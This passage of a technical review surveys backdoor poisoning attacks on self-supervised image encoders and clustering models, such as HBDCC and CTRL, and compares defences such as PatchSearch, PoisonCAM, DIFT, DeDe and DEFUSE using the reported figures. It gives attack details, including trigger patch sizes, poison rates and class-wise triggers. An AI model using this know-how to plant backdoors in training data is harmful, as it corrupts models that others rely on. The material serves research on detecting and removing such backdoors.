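An attacker could also give each of several classes its own trigger. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* with an attack they call HBDCC. The models they attacked sort images into clusters without labels. Like SimCLR, these models match two views of each image, but they also learn to assign both views to the same cluster. Accuracy here measures how well the clusters match the true classes.

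In the main experiments, each class had its own patch, and test images received a patch from another class. Zhou and colleagues first ran a control that Wang and colleagues leave out, testing a clean model on patched images. On ImageNet-10, which has 13,000 images in ten classes, accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 89.0%. The table compares this control with the poisoned models, all on patched images.

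| Poison rate | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-Dogs | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 89.0% | 36.5% | 74.5% |
| 5% | 86.8% | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 73.3% | 10.1% | 10.4% |
| 15% | 61.8% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 58.4% | 7.2% | 8.4% |

The control shows that poisoning caused nearly all of the damage. The effect varied greatly between datasets. At 5%, the attack had almost no effect on ImageNet-10 but made the clusters useless on STL-10, which also has ten classes.

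Zhou and colleagues also poisoned a single class of ImageNet-10 and put its trigger on images from the other classes. Accuracy on triggered images was 80.5%, compared with 73.3% when they poisoned several classes, and they conclude that poisoning several classes does more damage. But they don't report how many images they poisoned in the single-class attack, and the design of the patch matters at least as much as the number of classes. In another single-class experiment, three patch patterns gave accuracies of 73.2%, 77.9% and 83.1%, so the strongest pattern brought accuracy as low as the attack on several classes did. Normalized mutual information, another measure of how well clusters match classes, supports their conclusion. It fell to 55.7 with several classes but no lower than 68.9 in any single-class attack.

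The wider attack, HBDCC, uses a separate trigger for each class, so each trigger has only one class to move toward. HBDCC therefore resembles several concentrated attacks in the same dataset, and its success is consistent with the case for concentrated poison sets.

The attack was strongest with the middle patch size, a pattern similar to the one that Li and colleagues' model of CTRL predicts. At a poison rate of 10%, patches with sides of 40, 50 and 60 pixels lowered accuracy on triggered images to 82.9%, 73.3% and 79.4%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that cropping and color changes weaken the smallest patch, while the largest interferes with the picture. A blended trigger had little effect, with accuracy of 88.3% on clean images and 85.6% on triggered ones. An overlay therefore doesn't always cause a loss as large as the 39 points in the CIFAR-10 experiment with random poisoning, although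 the images, models and possibly the strength of the overlay differ.

Zhou and colleagues describe their attacker as having no access to labels, and they specify only that the algorithm samples the groups of images from the unlabeled data. In the experiments, however, they used the true classes to form the groups, which they say served only to define the groups and study the scope of the attack. Finding those groups is the hard part for an attacker without labels. They did not compare their groups with random ones, so the results do not show that random poisoning would be enough.

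## Defences and what they leave

Wang and colleagues tested two defences against their no-label attacks. Fine-tuning the encoder on labelled images left a strong backdoor on CIFAR-10 and a weaker one on ImageNet-100. PatchSearch, which finds and deletes suspicious training images, removed almost all of the attack's effect on ImageNet-100. Other teams have proposed defences that act during training, test the inputs to a finished encoder or repair the encoder, but they tested them on other attacks, not on poison sets chosen without labels.

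### Fine-tuning with labels

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, whereas a linear probe leaves it fixed. Because the victim's labeled images don't contain the trigger, fine-tuning on them may weaken the link between trigger and class. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that fine-tuning with a suitable configuration removes almost all existing backdoors.

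They fine-tuned poisoned SimCLR encoders on the labeled tenth of each training set, for 30 passes on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet-100.

| Dataset | Poison set | ASR, linear probe | ASR, fine-tuned | Clean accuracy, fine-tuned | Poison accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clustering | 98.80% | 83.15% | 88.21% | 24.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 88.21% | 70.36% | 88.09% | 35.25% |
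| CIFAR-10 | Label-aware | 99.60% or 95.34% | 67.57% | 88.54% | 36.52% |
| ImageNet-100 | Clustering | 40.30% | 4.18% | 64.14% | 57.98% |
| ImageNet-100 | Contrastive | 74.46% | 24.57% | 64.52% | 49.12% |
| ImageNet-100 | Label-aware | 53.53% or 74.99% | 19.54% | 64.14% | 51.56% |

The label-aware rows have two starting values because Wang and colleagues attacked two classes per dataset and do not say which one they fine-tuned.

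On ImageNet-100, the clustering attack lost nearly all its effect. The trigger still lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by six points, but a somewhat larger patch caused about the same drop in Saha and colleagues' clean encoders. The contrastive attack still lowered accuracy by 15 points.

On CIFAR-10, both no-label attacks kept a higher ASR than the label-aware one. This is weak evidence that they are harder to remove, since each figure comes from a single run and the classes may differ. It is unclear why fine-tuning worked so much better on ImageNet-100, where the poison rate was a tenth of that on CIFAR-10 and the victim had 13,000 labeled images instead of about 5,000. Wang and colleagues report one schedule per dataset, so other settings might have removed more.

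Fine-tuning also assumes that the labeled images are clean. In *DeDe*, Hou, Li and Yao (2024) trained classifiers on the features of an encoder backdoored with CTRL, which uses a faint color pattern as its trigger. The attack success rate was 63.8% when the classifier's training images were clean and 95.4% when 1% of them contained the trigger.

### Searching the training set for patches

PatchSearch comes from *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*. Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, reuse most of the procedure in their own method, PoisonCAM. It works as follows:

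1. The defender trains an encoder on the suspect images and sorts their features into clusters with K-means, using 1,000 clusters for ImageNet-100.
2. For a given image, the program finds the region that matters most for its cluster assignment. PatchSearch does this with Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image behind a model's output. The region becomes the candidate trigger.
3. The program pastes this region onto a fixed set of 1,000 images and counts how many move to another cluster. The count is the image's poison score.
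4. The defender takes the highest-scoring images and trains a classifier to distinguish pictures with one of their candidate triggers pasted on from ordinary training images.
5. The classifier checks the whole training set. The defender deletes every image it flags and trains a new encoder on the rest.

A patch of lawn pasted onto a teapot will rarely change the teapot's cluster, whereas a working trigger moves many different pictures. Scoring every image would take too long, so the program scores two images per cluster, drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats. With 1,000 clusters, the total is about

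$$2 \cdot 1000 \cdot (1 + 0.75 + 0.75^2 + \dots) = 8000$$

images out of roughly 127,000.

Wang and colleagues ran PatchSearch on ImageNet-100 against three poison sets.

| Poison set | Clean accuracy | Poison accuracy | Accuracy lost, points | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-aware | 61.36% | 55.86% | 5.50 | 1.68% |
| Contrastive | 61.44% | 55.94% | 5.50 | 2.44% |
| Clustering | 61.28% | 55.96% | 5.32 | 2.38% |

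They conclude that the no-label attacks are more resistant because their attack success rate is higher. The difference is at most 0.76 percentage points, or about 38 of 4,950 test images, and they report no repeated runs. The trigger lowered accuracy by about the same amount in all three models, and the drop was no larger than a patch can cause in a clean encoder. Measured by this drop, the no-label attacks were no more resistant than the label-aware one.

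Qian and colleagues measured how many clean images the defender had to delete, which the table doesn't show. They used ImageNet-100, with MoCo v3 as the victim. For each of ten target classes, they put a patch on about 650 images, half the class.

| Average over ten classes | No defense | PatchSearch | PoisonCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images deleted | – | 12,808 | 1,571 |
| Share of poisoned images found | – | 84.4% | 98.7% |
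| Share of deleted images that were poisoned | – | 5.4% | 49.3% |
| Clean accuracy | 69.3% | 66.9% | 69.7% |
| Poison accuracy | 43.0% | 58.5% | 63.2% |
| ASR | 38.8% | 4.8% | 0.7% |

PatchSearch deleted about a tenth of the dataset, which lowered clean accuracy by more than two points. It also failed on some classes, leaving an attack success rate of 24.5% for laptops and 15.1% for pirate ships.

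Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, tested PatchSearch against the patch attack of Saha and colleagues. Adding the classifier in step 4, trained with the help of 10,000 clean images, raised the share of poisoned images found from 23.1% to 98.3%.

PoisonCAM changes step 2. Instead of using Grad-CAM, it hides one random square of the image at a time and checks whether the image changes cluster. Hiding the trigger on a poisoned dog picture, for example, should send the picture back to the cluster of its real content. Each of the 256 masks gets a score $a_j$. The score is 1 if the cluster changes. Otherwise it lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the distance from the center of the original cluster. For each pixel, the program then computes

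$$A = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, a_j}{\sum_j m_j}$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if mask j covers the pixel and 0 if not. Suppose 20 masks cover a pixel of the trigger, and 18 of them change the cluster while two score 0.5. Then A is 0.95. A background pixel whose masks all score 0.1 gets 0.1. The candidate trigger is the square with the highest total. With Rottweilers as the target class, 96 of the 100 top candidates were real triggers, compared with three for PatchSearch.

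PoisonCAM needs no labels or clean images, but the trigger must be a small patch. A blended overlay covers the whole image, so masking one square cannot hide it. In their tests of PoisonCAM, Qian and colleagues always took the poisoned images from a known class. PatchSearch worked well on poison sets chosen without labels, so PoisonCAM plausibly would too, but nobody has measured this.

Damage can also remain when the ASR is low. On STL-10, PoisonCAM reduced the average ASR to 4.1%, but accuracy was 64.0% on clean images and only 51.9% on triggered ones. With cars as the target, the two accuracies were 62.8% and 43.6%. Without results from a clean encoder on the same triggered images, it is unclear how much of this loss the patch alone causes.

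### Looking for unusual density

Another way to find poisoned images is to measure how densely features are packed around each image. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) does this for CLIP, which learns from images with captions. The method compares the density around an image with the density around its neighbours and flags images that stand out. It doesn't need class labels or a visible trigger patch.

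Chen and colleagues retested the detector on several attacks and reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect detector. Their main test appears to have used equal numbers of clean and triggered images, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The detector scored 0.96 on an attack that poisons images and captions together, but 0.52 on the patch attack of Saha and colleagues, 0.47 on CTRL and 0.51 on BLTO, which uses an optimized trigger. These results come from a team with a competing method, and none of the attacks involved choosing images without labels. They still give little reason to expect the detector to work on encoders trained on images alone.

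*DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses density to pick out suspected poison images while the encoder is still training. It defines an image's density as $1/d_k$, where $d_k$ is the distance from the image's features to those of its k-th nearest neighbor, and flags the images with the highest density.

Ordinary images can also be densely packed, so the defender provides ten clean images of each class as anchors. For each suspect, the program computes the average distance to each class's anchors and records the smallest average. A clean truck should be close to the truck anchors. Zhu and colleagues found that poisoned images tend to be far from the anchors of all classes. The program repeats the search after each pass through the data and keeps as suspects only the images it flags every time. It then adds other images with similar features to this set.

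Deleting these images is not enough, because the encoder has already learned from them. DIFT therefore trains the encoder briefly on the n flagged images to push their features $x_i$ apart, by minimizing

$$-\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \sqrt{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon} \; + \; \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2$$

The first part rewards large distances between poisoned images. The second, weighted by λ, stops the features from growing without limit. The small constant ε is there for numerical stability. Normal training then continues on the remaining images.

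Against CTRL at a poison rate of 1%, DIFT lowered the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 98–99% to about 2% for SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL, and on ImageNet-100, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, from 49–67% to 4–5%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 4.4 points. Without the step that pushes features apart, the ASR for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 was still 86.4%. An older method, which filters with a standard density-based clustering algorithm and retrains the encoder, left an ASR of about 50% on CIFAR-10.

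DIFT doesn't need a visible patch, but its anchors require labeled images, 1,000 for a hundred classes. A victim who cannot sort the cell images in CEM500K could not provide these labels. The attacks in the tests also used a known class.

DIFT may work less well on the no-label attack because its anchor check assumes that poisoned images lie far from every class. In the plot by Wang and colleagues, contrastive selection placed most triggered test images in a single class. If the poisoned training images also lie there, they would be close to that class's anchors, and the check could miss them.

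### Testing the inputs to a finished encoder

A user who downloads an encoder may have no access to its training data, so DeDe checks each image given to the encoder. The defender trains a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct images from the encoder's features and a few visible fragments. The defender hides 90% of each image by default during training and about 99% during testing, so the decoder has to rely mostly on the features. If a trigger makes the encoder give a picture of a cat the features of an airplane, the reconstruction should look little like the cat. DeDe flags an image if the squared difference between it and its reconstruction exceeds 1.5 times the average training error.

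The decoder's training images need no labels. They can come from another dataset, and a small share of them can be poisoned. The defence also works when the trigger isn't a visible patch. Hou and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.912 for CTRL and between 0.925 and 1.0 for the other attacks. The AUC is the probability that a random triggered image has a larger error than a random clean one. Filtering out the flagged images reduced the ASR of CTRL from 95.4% to 4.8%.

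CTRL is the only attack in these tests that poisons uncaptioned images. The others either alter the encoder directly or poison images that have captions. For CTRL, Hou and colleagues also changed the decoder's training by adding noise images and hiding less of each picture. A defender who does not know which attack to expect might not make these changes.

DEFUSE follows the same idea with a stronger image generator. It comes from the team behind the Noisy Alignment attack. The defender adapts a pretrained diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, to generate a picture from the suspect encoder's features. A separate encoder, DINOv2, then compares the generated picture x̂ with the original x:

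$$s(x) = \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(x),\, \phi(\hat{x})\big)$$

Here φ gives DINOv2's features. The score compares features instead of pixels because two pictures of the same dog in different poses have very different pixels. A low score suggests that the suspect encoder encoded the image as something else.

| Attack | AUPRC, DeDe | AUPRC, DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Patch attack of Saha and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.81 |
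| CTRL | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| BLTO | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Poisoned images and captions | 0.59 | 0.96 |

Chen and colleagues attribute DeDe's poor results to their larger images, 224 by 224 pixels, and say the original tests used 64 by 64. But Hou and colleagues list 224 by 224 for CLIP and report perfect detection of the attack that uses poisoned captions. Resolution alone therefore can't explain the disagreement.

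DEFUSE would also raise many false alarms if triggered images were rare. Against the patch attack, it found 85.2% of triggered images, and 81.0% of the images it flagged were triggered. If the test had equal numbers of clean and triggered images, it wrongly flagged about 20% of the clean ones. At the same rates, in a set of 10,000 images with 100 triggered, DEFUSE would flag 85 triggered images and 1,980 clean ones. Chen and colleagues found that almost all of the defences failed when only 1% of the images were poisoned and the defender could discard at most 10%. Only the attack with poisoned captions remained detectable, by DEFUSE and by Huang and colleagues' method.

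The diffusion model can also replace suspicious images with cleaned versions. For the attack with poisoned captions, this lowered the ASR from 95.2% to 8.0%, but accuracy on triggered images rose only from 0% to 22.0%, far below the encoder's clean accuracy of 62.9%. DEFUSE needs neither labels nor a visible patch, and poisoning up to 3.33% of the diffusion model's training data had little effect. Neither DEFUSE nor DeDe has been tested against a poison set chosen without labels.

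### Repairing the encoder with a clean teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Zhou and colleagues used it to repair a model poisoned with HBDCC, their attack on networks that sort images into clusters. The student starts as the poisoned model, and the teacher is a clean one. Besides the usual losses, the student pays a penalty when its cluster probabilities $q_S$ differ from the teacher's $q_T$:

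$$\sum_k q_T(k) \log \frac{q_T(k)}{q_S(k)}$$

If the teacher gives two clusters probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the student gives both 0.5, the penalty is 0.37. The penalty is zero when the teacher and student give the same probabilities.

Fifty passes of distillation over clean images raised clustering accuracy on triggered ImageNet-10 images from 73.3% to 85.8%. A clean model reached 89.0% on triggered images, so distillation recovered about four fifths of the lost accuracy. These clustering accuracies are not comparable with linear-probe results.

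The defence needs no labels and doesn't search for a patch, but it does need a clean teacher and clean images amounting to about 10% of the dataset. Zhou and colleagues screened these images by hand. A defender could use the clean teacher directly, so the repair is worthwhile only if the student ends up better. Zhou and colleagues do not compare the two. They also formed the poisoned groups from true classes, so they did not test label-free selection.

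| Defense | Labels needed | Clean images needed | Visible patch needed | Tested on a no-label poison set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, labeled | No | Yes |
| PatchSearch | No | Not for the search | Yes | Yes, on ImageNet-100 |
| PoisonCAM | No | No | Yes | No |
| Huang and colleagues' detector | No | No | No | No |
| DIFT | Yes, for the anchors | Ten per class | No | No |
| DeDe | No | Mostly clean images | No | No |
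| DEFUSE | No | Mostly clean images | No | No |
| Distillation | No | About 10% of the dataset, and a clean teacher | No | No |

### Are compact poison sets easier to detect?

Contrastive selection chooses images that resemble each other, but this doesn't necessarily make the poison set easier for density-based detectors to find. The attacker measures similarity in a clean encoder before adding the trigger, while the detectors measure it in the victim's encoder after it has trained on the trigger. A set can be compact in the first encoder without being compact in the second.

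Zhu and colleagues argue that poisoned images inevitably end up close together in the victim's features. Their proof bounds the distance between images with an expression that contains

$$(1 - \gamma^2) D + \frac{\gamma^2 D}{C}$$

where γ is the poison rate, D the largest possible distance between two input images, and C the strength of the backdoor. At a poison rate of 1%, γ² is 0.0001, so even an infinitely strong backdoor lowers this expression by only 0.01%. The proof therefore says almost nothing about realistic poison rates, and the case for high density rests on the experiments.

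Those experiments used poison sets from one class, so they can't separate the effect of similar content from the effect of a shared trigger. Dai and colleagues found that adding the trigger to test images from many classes drew the images' features together. A scattered poison set might therefore also become dense during training. But the density detector built for CLIP did no better than chance on three attacks whose poisoned images all came from one class.

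How well PatchSearch and PoisonCAM work depends on how strongly the trigger changes the clusters. Random poison sets usually produce weaker backdoors, so they might be harder to find because the trigger has less effect. But the class results from Qian and colleagues show no simple relationship between the strength of a backdoor and how well the defence works. PatchSearch reduced the ASR for Rottweilers from 63.9% to 0.4%, but for laptops only from 52.4% to 24.5%. For pickup trucks, where the backdoor was already weak, it reduced the ASR from 9.3% to 0.3%.

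The PatchSearch test by Wang and colleagues cannot settle the question, because all three poison sets came almost entirely from one class and none was chosen at random. Even with a random set for comparison, a lower detection rate would be hard to interpret unless the backdoors were equally strong.
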